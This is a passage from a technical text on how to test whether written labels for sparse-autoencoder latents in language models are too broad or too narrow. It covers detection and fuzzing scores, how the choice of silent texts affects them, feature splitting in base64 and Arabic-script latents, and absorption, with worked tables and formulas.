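| Patterns for another | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The patterns in the top row are too narrow. They are nearly always right when they match, but they miss 44% of the firings. A test that used only matches would have made them look almost perfect. The patterns in the bottom row describe almost nothing the latent does. The latent could still be meaningful, because a list of word patterns would also fail to describe a latent for sarcasm or for neuroscience.

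The method also gave different results for the two main autoencoder designs, TopK and ReLU. At the same width and a similar L0, TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU ones and slightly lower precision, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings. This is plausible because keeping only the largest activations removes many weak firings, which are the least likely to fit a pattern. Raising the threshold on a ReLU latent has the same effect, so comparing the designs at several thresholds would show how much of TopK's advantage remains.

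Latents that fire very often can score well even with a trivial pattern. If 512 of an autoencoder's 2,048 latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. A pattern consisting of a single wildcard matches every token, so for the average latent it has 100% recall and 25% precision. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that the high scores in this setting don't mean the latents are better.

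### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues designed two tests that are cheaper than simulation and work with ordinary written labels. In detection, a judge model is given the label and several whole texts, and predicts whether the latent fires on each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge model classifies whether they fit the label. Using Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each would cost about $600 to $700 with either test, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

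Detection and fuzzing can both expose a label that is too narrow. One latent fires on "buffer" but also on "buffs" and "Buffy". A label based on the examples that activated it most strongly mentioned only buffers that separate or protect things, and scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing. A label that also covered the slang and the television character scored 0.93 and 0.95.

The two tests can disagree about a broad label. Another latent fires on "is" in some sentences, and its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked verbs were easy to tell from wrongly marked words. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly any text contains such a verb. The label describes the right kind of word but not the context in which the latent fires. The web address label, which had a similar problem, scored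 0.97 on fuzzing, where the judge didn't have to find the firing tokens itself.

Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the raters judged how well a label fitted a given passage, on a scale much like the one Anthropic used for specificity. Agreement with these ratings is good evidence that a score detects false firings, but much weaker evidence that it detects labels that are too broad.

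### How the choice of silent texts changes the score

Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 texts where the latent fires and 100 where it doesn't, and Boggust and colleagues use 50 of each. This even split can give a perfect score to a label that is far too broad.

Suppose that 1,000 out of a million passages contain the word "stop". In 100 of them it follows a negated verb and the latent fires. In the other 900 the latent is silent. A judge that makes no mistakes tests the label "stop" on the 100 firing passages and on different sets of silent ones:

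| Silent passages in the test | Accuracy of the label | Latent's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 100% | 100% |
| 50 random, 50 containing "stop" | 75% | 67% |
| 100 containing "stop" | 50% | 50% |
| all 999,900 | 99.9% | 10% |

The correct label, "stop after a negated verb", gets 100% in every row. Random silent passages do not distinguish the two labels, because only about one in 1,100 contains "stop". Silent passages that contain the word distinguish them clearly.

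The latent's sensitivity is 10%, because ordinary text has nine counterexamples for every firing. Even the harder tests include only 50 or 100 counterexamples, too few to match that ratio, so they overstate the sensitivity unless the results are reweighted.

Paulo and colleagues note that most latents fire in less than 0.1% of text, so random silent texts rarely contain the same words as the firing ones. The test therefore can't show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in certain contexts. They suggest using silent texts on which latents with similar decoder directions fire. They also cite work showing that a significant fraction of current labels don't distinguish such latents, which suggests that many labels would score lower on this harder test.

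Changing the texts is not enough if the formula also hides the error. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports detection and fuzzing as AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random firing text above a random silent one, with ties counting as half. On all million passages, the AUC of "stop" is

$$\frac{999{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 900}{999{,}900} \approx 0.9995$$

because the 900 counterexamples disappear among the other silent passages. Precision uses the same judgements but divides by the 1,000 passages that fit the label, and comes out at 10%.

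Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in real units by testing concepts made twice as broad. Each score should have fallen by more than a negligible amount, and the table shows how often it did.

| Score | Units whose score fell |
|---|---|
| Share of firings that fit the label | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% |
| AUC | 59% |
| F1 | 99.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a label's accuracy on inputs where the latent fires and its accuracy on inputs where the latent is silent. In simulations with ideal neurons, balanced accuracy and AUC worked well for concepts present in more than 10% of inputs and failed for rare ones. Most latents represent rare concepts.

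### Scoring a rule on the whole vocabulary

Testing every possible input avoids having to choose silent texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) could do this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* because they studied single tokens. They looked at how latents in Gemma 2 2B respond to a token's first letter, using 168,964 tokens made of English letters. For each letter, they considered the latents that fire on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it and took the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall.

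Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for each latent after reading 30 tokens on which the latent fires and 30 on which it doesn't. The two groups matched in token length, frequency and whether the tokens were English words, so a rule couldn't succeed by relying on those properties. In a separate request, the model received only the rule and a held-out set of tokens, and selected the tokens that satisfied the rule.

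On held-out samples with equal numbers from each group, broad descriptions did best:

| Description of the latent | F1 on the equal-sized sample |
|---|---|
| Contains the letter | 0.78 |
| Rule written by the model | 0.73 |
| Starts with the letter | 0.56 |

On the whole test vocabulary, the advantage disappeared, and all the descriptions scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The score for "contains b" fell from 0.93 to 0.55. The latent for b fires on some tokens with the letter further in, such as "getBean" and "listBox", and covering these raises the description's score. But "contains b" also covers many tokens on which the latent does not fire, and an equal-sized sample includes too few of them to lower the score much.

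Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring descriptions on the whole vocabulary. Labels about passages have no complete list of inputs, so they have to be scored on a large random sample or a reweighted one.

A separate test used a balanced sample to measure how many latents a short rule can describe. The model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on held-out tokens. Balanced accuracy is lenient towards broad rules, so the share of latents with an accurate rule may be even lower.

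### Writing texts from the label

A label that is too broad is easiest to detect with texts written to fit it, because every text that doesn't activate the latent counts against the label. For each of OpenAI's neuron labels, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence containing each one. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% to be valid. To detect labels that are too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the label. For labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly, they used a program instead.

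The test exposed errors that simulation had missed. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One labelled as firing on four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The average F1 over the 300 high-scoring neurons tested was 0.56.

F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1, so among these neurons a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. However, all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and the correlation could well be positive over the full range. When Huang and colleagues paired the neurons with random labels, F1 was zero.

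Using only texts written for the test would favor labels that are too narrow. Narrowing "days of the week" to "Wednesday" would improve the score, even if the neuron also fired on "Tuesday". Oikarinen and colleagues simulated such narrowing by removing half the instances of each correct concept. A score that counts only how often the unit fires on the concept fell for 46% of units. Huang and colleagues' test guards against overly narrow labels by including text from the corpus.

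A silent text may also be the latent's fault, which the label-free test by Tian and colleagues can help to show.

### Separating several kinds of mismatch

Puri and colleagues combine written and natural texts in FADE. Besides a score for how well steering with the unit produces the concept, it has three scores for how the unit responds to text:

- **Clarity** compares activations on texts written from the label with activations on ordinary text.
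- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison between judged ordinary texts with and without the concept.
- **Purity** ranks the judged texts by activation and averages the unit's specificity over all possible thresholds.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $A$ is the probability that a text with the concept has a higher activation than one without it, the score is $|2A-1|$. Suppose a latent fires on a share $s$ of the texts with the concept and on none of the others. If ties count as half, $A = (1+s)/2$ and the score is $s$, the latent's sensitivity on those texts. Ties matter because most activations are zero. Puri and colleagues' printed formula counts ties as zero, so a latent that never fires would have $A = 0$ and a perfect score of 1.

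Comparing the scores helps to identify how a label falls short. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low, presumably because a model prompted to write about belts writes mostly about clothing. Another unit's label captures its main concept, but its low purity shows that it also responds to other things.

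The "belt" label passes the tests on natural text because of how Puri and colleagues choose the texts. They take the 50 texts with the strongest activations and draw the other 450 equally from four ranges of activation, the highest of which covers the top 5% of texts. If a latent fires on one text in a thousand, it fires on only 2% of the texts in that range, so about two of the 450 make it fire. For a rare latent, the sample is therefore close to a mixture of the strongest texts and random ones, and the tests miss the same kind of error that simulation misses.

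Puri and colleagues used the same procedure to label neurons and latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with these average scores:

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Latents, width 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Latents, width 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The latents have higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity, and clarity falls further in the wider autoencoder. It also falls with Neuronpedia's labels for the same two autoencoders, from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suggest that wider autoencoders split concepts so finely that the labelling model can't state them precisely. Missed instances could also lower clarity, but Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities above 0.9 at a width of 65,000. Imprecise labels are therefore probably the larger cause, at least for latents like those that passed their filters.

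FADE also shows that simulation scores can miss false firings. In a set of labelled neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and lower purity. This can happen because the five passages that activate a neuron most strongly can share one meaning while its weaker firings have others.

The table assumes a reliable judge and a rare concept.

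| Score | Texts in the test | Error it detects | Error it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | strongest firings and a few random texts | label too narrow for the strongest firings | label too broad; other meanings among weaker firings |
| Neuron to Graph, on random firings and matches | random firings and text that matches the pattern | pattern too narrow or too broad | none of the two, but it works only for concepts that word patterns can describe |
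| Detection with random silent texts | firings of all strengths and as many random silent texts | label too narrow | label too broad |
| Detection with related silent texts | the same firings and silent texts close to the concept | label too narrow or too broad | how much too broad, unless reweighted |
| Fuzzing | texts with correctly and wrongly marked tokens | label that describes the wrong tokens | label that leaves out the necessary context |
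| Texts written from the label, including clarity | new texts that fit the label | label too broad, or latent insensitive | label too narrow |
| Responsiveness and purity | strongest firings and mostly silent texts | other meanings among strong firings | label too broad |

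## Tracing missed instances to their cause

A sensitivity of 60% means that a latent missed two in five instances, but it does not show why. The misses may come from mistakes in the test, they may all be of one kind, or they may have nothing in common. To find out, a researcher has to collect the missed instances and examine them, checking first for causes unrelated to the latent.

### Ruling out the test

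Four faults in a test can make a latent appear to miss an instance.

- The concept may not be there, as in many of the misses that Karne read. Someone should check a random sample of the misses, mixed with instances on which the latent fired.
- The snippet may leave out earlier text that the latent depends on. Running the whole document and checking the same token again will show this.
- The threshold may be too high. If the activation on the missed token is above zero, a lower threshold recovers the instance, usually at some cost in specificity.
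- The latent may fire on a neighbouring token, as the DNA latent did when it started one token late.

Counting a firing up to two tokens away as a hit is harmless for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, because a five-token window contains a chance firing only 0.5% of the time. For a latent that fires on one token in twenty, the window contains a chance firing 23% of the time, so some real misses would be counted as hits.

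When a latent's activation is zero, its pre-activation, the value the encoder computed before setting it to zero, can still show how close it came to firing. Bolik and colleagues use this value to sort inactive latents into two groups. Some are close to zero, so slightly stronger evidence might have made them fire. Others are clearly negative, and no reasonable threshold would recover them. If the autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, that threshold is the boundary between the groups. Otherwise, Bolik and colleagues use 0.1, which they describe as a pragmatic choice. In a TopK autoencoder, it also helps to check the latent's rank, because a latent can have a large positive pre-activation and still fall just outside the top $k$.

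### Which latents fire instead

The next step is to list the other latents that fire on the missed tokens. Dozens of latents fire on a typical token, and most are unrelated to the concept. Comparing each candidate's firing rate on missed and caught instances, and then checking its specificity, removes most of them from the list. The table uses the illustrative Arabic script latent from earlier, which caught 780 of 1,300 tokens and missed 520. The four candidates are also invented.

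| Candidate | Fires on missed instances | Fires on caught instances | Specificity for Arabic script |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1% | 95% |
| B | 17% | 0% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 58% | 0.2% |
| D | 85% | 90% | 56% |

Candidates A and B are specific to Arabic and fire almost only where the main latent doesn't, so they probably mark two kinds of Arabic text that the main latent misses. C fires on nearly half of all text. D looks like a latent for non-Latin scripts in general, and it fires on Arabic whether or not the main latent does, so it doesn't help explain the misses.

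Someone then has to read the tokens on which A fires and work out what they share. A good start is to sort them by the token itself, its position in the word, and what comes before and after it. A pattern explains the misses only if it is absent from the caught instances.

### The gaps in Arabic and Hebrew

To find out why their Arabic script latent, A/1/3450, missed some Arabic text, Bricken and colleagues displayed every latent active on a sample of Arabic text. (In these names, the letter identifies the language model, the middle number the autoencoder and the last number the latent.) On the five occurrences of the prefix "al-" that A/1/3450 missed, another latent specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, fired instead. Where the tokenizer splits a character, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last token, and A/1/3399 fires on the first.

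The misses on split characters make sense given the next token that A/1/3450 predicts. The latent raises the probability of Arabic characters, especially the bytes d8 and d9, which begin many Arabic letters. This prediction is good after a complete letter but would be wrong straight after d8, where the second half of the letter has to come next. The prefix "al-" also narrows what can follow, because it attaches to nouns and adjectives, so a separate latent for it is plausible.

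Five examples can suggest a rule about "al-" but not confirm it. Even if these were the only occurrences in the sample, five misses out of five would be compatible with a true miss rate as low as 57%. A text search for every "al-" in the 40 million tokens that Bricken and colleagues used for their correlations would settle the matter with little effort.

The Hebrew latent, A/1/416, seems to have the same kind of gap. Another latent, A/1/1016, fires on the byte d7 and predicts the bytes that can complete a Hebrew letter. In UTF-8, d7 begins only characters in the Hebrew block, so a latent that fired only on d7 would be perfectly specific to Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues say only that A/1/1016 may explain some of the missing sensitivity. Recomputing the 0.55 correlation without the d7 tokens would show how much it explains.

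### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues saw what they call feature splitting when they trained autoencoders of different sizes. In the smallest, with 512 latents, one latent (A/0/45) seems to fire on every token of base64 text. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents has three for base64, which together appear to cover the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

Two of the three latents are easy to tell apart, because A/1/2357, the latent in the rule-based test, fires mostly on letters and A/1/2364 fires mostly on digits. They predict mostly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives far less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit, even in a random string.

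The third latent, A/1/1544, followed no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that the latent fires on base64 that encodes readable text rather than images or other binary data. To check, Bricken and colleagues decoded the strongest examples of all three latents. Base64 decodes only in blocks of four characters, and a passage can begin in the middle of a block, so they looked in each example for the substring that decoded to the most readable characters.

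Such a search will find a little readable text in anything, because 37% of random bytes are printable characters. Bricken and colleagues could rule out chance because, of the three latents, only A/1/1544 had top examples containing substrings that decoded to text.

A researcher could have guessed that letters and digits might behave differently, or noticed it by reading the misses. Reading the strings wouldn't reveal the distinction behind A/1/1544, because base64 that encodes ASCII text looks as random as base64 that doesn't. Test cases written from the label "base64" would probably not have included it either. A one-layer model presumably doesn't decode the strings, but regularities in their characters may be enough to tell them apart. For example, the byte for an ASCII character always starts with a zero, so the first character of each block must come from the first half of the base64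 alphabet (A to Z or a to f).

The small autoencoder can also help find misses without a hand-written rule. Tokens on which A/0/45 fires and A/1/2357 doesn't are candidates, although this method won't find base64 that both latents miss. To match latents across autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and keep the higher value. They count a pair as related if that value is above about 0.4. Latents merge as well as split when the autoencoder gets wider, so the resulting map isn't a simple tree.

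### Writing a narrower label

Each of these findings suggests a more accurate label.

| Latent | Original label | Narrower label |
|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script | Arabic script, on the last token of each character, except the prefix "al-" |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew script | Hebrew script, probably except the byte d7 |
| A/1/2357 | Base64 | Letters in base64 strings |
| A/1/1544 | Base64 | Base64 strings that encode readable text |

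Suppose that 380 of the illustrative latent's 520 misses are first bytes and 90 are "al-". If the latent never fires on either, the narrower label that excludes both covers 830 tokens, of which the latent catches 780. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 94%, but the latent hasn't changed, so anyone using it to detect Arabic script will still miss 40% of the tokens.

Adding exceptions to a label is also an easy way to fool oneself, because excluding every group of misses would eventually bring any latent's sensitivity to 100%. An exception is more credible if someone can apply it without looking at activations, and if another latent fires on the excluded cases. The new label then needs a test on new text.

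### Measuring several latents together

Someone who needs to detect the whole concept can treat several latents as one detector that fires whenever any of them does. Choosing which latents to include is hard because adding more can never lower the group's sensitivity, so a large enough group will cover any concept. If each latent fired at random on 1% of tokens, 50 of them would cover 39% of any concept and 300 would cover 95%.

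*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* proposes a step-by-step method for image models:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the instances still uncovered.
2. Add it to the group and remove the instances it covers.
3. Repeat until the group's $F_1$ score stops rising.

In the first step, a candidate's firings on instances already covered count against it, which favours latents that complement the group. The match is scored by

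$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is the candidate's specificity and $R$ its sensitivity, both measured against the uncovered instances. The paper recommends $\beta = 0.5$, which gives specificity more weight. Low sensitivity in one latent matters less because others can fill the gaps, whereas the group keeps every false firing of every member.

Applied to the illustrative latent and its candidates, the method gives:

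| Group | True firings | False firings | Sensitivity | Specificity | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 780 | 183 | 60% | 81% | 0.69 |
| with A | 1,160 | 203 | 89% | 85% | 0.87 |
| with A and B | 1,250 | 213 | 96% | 85% | 0.90 |
| with A, B and D | 1,280 | 1,113 | 98% | 53% | 0.69 |

Adding latents A and B to the group raises specificity as well as sensitivity, because both are more specific than the main latent. Latent D would add 30 true firings and 900 false ones, so the method stops before including it. If only sensitivity were reported, the largest group would look best.

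Half of the 312 attributes annotated in the paper's bird photographs needed five latents or fewer. Very few needed more than ten, and the paper suggests that the autoencoder hasn't properly learned those. To allow for chance matches, the paper subtracts the score that the same method achieves with an untrained autoencoder. Testing the final group of latents on data not used to choose it is a further safeguard.

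A group can match the annotations well by responding to something that merely accompanies the concept. The paper tests for this by checking whether the group switches on or off between paired photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast. As TopK autoencoders got wider, their groups matched the annotations better over most of the range of widths, but their response to the edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. For text, the equivalent would be pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain the concept.

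Some concepts need a detector that fires only when all their latents are active, which is the rule Zhang and colleagues use to define a group. The paper's example of splitting is "striped belly", which might divide into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region. A detector that fires when either is active would also accept a striped wing. Zhang and colleagues measure error by adding missed instances to wrongly included ones. For a rare concept, this sum has the same weakness as plain accuracy, so the two counts should be reported separately.

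In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use groups of latents to detect splitting. The task is to recognize a token's first letter from the latents active on it. They train a classifier on the best $k$ latents and count a split whenever adding one more latent raises its $F_1$ by over 0.03. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, adding a second latent raised the score sharply for the letter L, because one latent fires on tokens starting with "l" and the other on tokens starting with "L". The score for N hardly changed. They regard such splits as fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and label.

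### What full coverage of a category costs

Grammar provides a larger test, because linguists have labelled the part of speech of every word in some collections of text. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used one with about 252,000 tokens and 17 categories, together with a 131,072-latent autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. For each category, they ranked latents by their weight in a classifier and added them in that order. The coverage of the first $k$ latents, $L^{(k)}$, is the group's sensitivity:

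$$\mathrm{Cov}(k) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some latent in } L^{(k)} \text{ fires on } t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the category. They stopped at the smallest $k$ that reached 95%. This took 498 different latents across all the categories. The average was more than 30 per category, since some latents belong to several groups.

On new text from the same source, the groups still covered about 95% or more of most categories, but they were much less specific. On a separate set of short sentences such as "I see the dog", the average sensitivity was 94% and the average specificity only 19%, or about five groups firing on each word, one of them correct. Some of the excess came from latents that respond to the first token of any text, since that token makes up a large part of such a short sentence. On the ordinary text, between three and four groups fired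 on a typical token.

The low specificity is partly due to the rule that a group counts as firing when any one of its latents fires. A classifier using the same 498 latents identified the part of speech with close to 88% accuracy, about the same as a classifier using every latent. The 498 latents therefore carry enough information to tell the categories apart, but the rule can't use it. Unlike the rule, a classifier can treat a latent's firing as evidence against a category and give strong activations more weight than weak ones.

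### Latents that fall silent when concepts combine

Some misses depend on the other words in the sentence. Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun switched off many of the noun's latents. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and losses tended to be greater in later layers.

Autoencoders don't always do this. Bolik and colleagues also trained them on artificial activations made by adding known directions. If the autoencoder was wide enough, a combination of two concepts activated nearly the same latents as the concepts did separately. TopK autoencoders are an exception in principle, because each additional active latent must displace another.

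In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. About 80% of these had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few were clearly negative. The concept may therefore have faded after the earlier layer rather than been actively suppressed. In Mistral 7B, however, almost all such latents had clearly negative pre-activations, so this explanation doesn't apply to every model.

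Absorption by more specific latents could account for some of the losses. But Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption but don't eliminate it, lost latents at broadly similar rates. This is only moderate evidence against absorption as an explanation. Interference between overlapping directions could also contribute. Adding random latent directions to a noun's activation vector switched off a comparable share of latents in some layers, but didn't reproduce the increase in losses with depth.

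A practical way to investigate an individual miss is to simplify the sentence. If a "shovel" latent does not fire on "a rusty yellow shovel", a researcher can remove the adjectives one at a time and see when it fires again. Replacing the adjectives with a neutral word such as "this" helps separate the effect of their meaning from the effect of the noun's position.

Using several latents makes missed instances somewhat less likely. If three shovel latents each had a 40% chance of failing to activate, and these failures were independent, all three would fail together only about 6% of the time. In practice the same adjectives probably affect all three, so the benefit would be smaller.

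### The label, the latent or the single unit

When the misses follow a rule that someone can state, the simplest explanation is that the label is wrong, and rewriting it is the right response. For example, the label "Arabic script" was too broad for A/1/3450.

The latent is the cause when the instances it misses look just like the ones it catches. A linear probe trained on the same activations helps to confirm this. If the probe detects the concept in the missed instances, the information was available and the latent failed to fire on it. Chanin and colleagues use this comparison in their test for absorption. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the concept at that point, or not in a form a linear classifier can detect. This might happen in the first few letters of a DNA sequence, where the model has too little context to identify the sequence as DNA.

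Base64 is harder to fit into either category, because the number of base64 latents depends on the autoencoder width the researcher chose, and so does whether "base64" is a good label. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a large set of very specific features in tight clusters, and that a small autoencoder returns a summary of each cluster. On this view, the single base64 latent isn't a basic unit of the model, and the gaps in A/1/2357 aren't defects.

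*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) supports part of this account. Its method moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction. Some of the larger autoencoder's latents are finer versions of latents in the smaller one, while others add information the smaller one lacked. We therefore can't assume that any width gives the correct list of concepts. I think the assumption of a single unit is thus the weakest of the three for any broad concept, which is a reason to look for a group of latents before calling one defective.

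But finding a group of latents doesn't prove that the model has the concept either. Bondielli and colleagues point out that a category with only a few words, such as determiners, could be covered by separate latents for "the", "a" and so on, with nothing representing determiners in general. When they gave each word an arbitrary category, a classifier still reached 54% accuracy just by recognizing words. Choosing the group on some words and testing it on others would help distinguish the two possibilities for nouns and verbs, but English has too few determiners for this test to work well on them.

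## Absorption of a general latent by specific ones

Some misses follow no rule that a better label could state. A latent may fire on nearly every word that begins with S but not on "short", because the latent for "short" also carries the information that the word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues named this effect "absorption" and were the first to study it systematically.

### Why training rewards the gap

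Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The word "short" has both properties, so its activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction rebuilds this vector by firing both at strength 1, which costs 2 under the sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions needs an activation of only

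$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

and rebuilds the vector equally well. The general latent must then stay silent on "short", since firing would add the S direction a second time. Encoder weights of $f_1 - f_2$ produce exactly this behaviour. They give 1 on an ordinary S word and $(f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 0$ on "short".

Intermediate solutions are also cheaper than having two separate latents. If the "short" latent supplies a share $\delta$ of the S direction, the general latent only has to supply the remaining $1-\delta$, and the total cost is

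$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so training keeps pushing towards full absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result with a simpler penalty of $2-\delta$, because they allow the decoder direction of the "short" latent to grow longer than 1. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ places for another latent, which improves reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a variant of the TopK autoencoder.

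They first demonstrated the effect on artificial data with four known concepts. One occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer concepts (the child) occurred only with the common one (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. Its specificity was still perfect, but it missed a fifth of the parent's occurrences, for a sensitivity of 80%.

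In a second run, the parent's strength varied from input to input.

| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child latent that always supplies about 0.78 units of the parent's direction, with the parent latent supplying the rest. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The second and third rows count as firings at a threshold of zero but as misses at a threshold of 0.3. When raising the threshold lowers a latent's sensitivity, some of the drop may therefore be due to absorption.

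### The missing word

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The word's spelling determines the right answer, so they didn't need a judge. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation vectors of 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They took the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. These latents varied widely in quality, but they didn't match the probes in any autoencoder.

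In one autoencoder from layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" latent, with an $F_1$ of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

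Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of the 25 wrong letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which makes S at least 400 times less probable relative to a typical wrong letter. Every other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the S component of the "short" latent, not on something else about the word.

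In absorption, the S direction is still in the reconstruction, but a different latent supplies it. In an ordinary miss, the autoencoder may have lost the information, so the direction ends up in the reconstruction error. The Arabic script latent that skips the prefix "al-" could be another example of absorption, but confirming this would require measuring how much of the general Arabic direction the prefix's own latent carries.

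Absorption can also make an intervention fail. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gives by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and turning on the latent for a different letter. In the best autoencoders this worked well on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a latent to zero has no effect on a word where it is already zero.

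### Counting absorptions

The rule that Chanin and colleagues use to count cases has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents with the 0.03 test for feature splitting, so that ordinary splits don't count as absorption.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
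4. On each of these tokens, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
5. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. It is lower than the miss rate because only some misses count as absorptions. Suppose the probe recognizes 1,000 S words, the main latent fires on 850 of them, and 60 of the 150 misses are absorptions. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the latent misses 15% of the words. In the other 90 cases, several latents may share the S direction, or the autoencoder may have lost it.

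Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values gives similar results. The cosine threshold is very lenient, because two random directions in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors, typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. Whether a latent counts as absorbing therefore depends mostly on the requirement that it have a dominant effect on the answer.

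This makes the rule conservative. It doesn't count partial absorption or cases where two or more latents absorb the concept together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the original token has little effect.

An appendix by Chanin and colleagues suggests a more flexible version that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. Let $a$ be the activation vector, $d_p$ the probe's direction, and $\hat{a}_l$ the part of the reconstruction that comes from latent $l$. The latent's share is

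$$c_l = \frac{\hat{a}_l \cdot d_p}{a \cdot d_p}$$

A token counts as an absorption if the main latents' shares add up to at most a threshold $\tau_m$ and the largest shares among the other latents add up to more than a second threshold $\tau_c$. In the second row of the table above, the parent latent has a share of 0.22 and the child latent 0.78. This row counts with $\tau_m = 0.3$ and $\tau_c = 0.5$, but not with $\tau_m = 0$. The result therefore depends on the thresholds, which are hard to set in a principled way, according to the appendix.

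*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the original rule in the same directions after manual inspection found absorptions that the rule had missed. Its version works at every layer, detects partial absorption and allows several absorbing latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025), which uses the benchmark, explains that the benchmark's "absorption fraction" includes cases where the general latent still fires, but more weakly. A latent can therefore have both a high absorption fraction and good sensitivity at a threshold of zero. The stricter count is more useful for checking a label because it includes only words on which the latent does not fire at all. Measuring shares also loses the causal evidence, since a direction can be present in a vector without the model using it.

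### Precision and recall against L0

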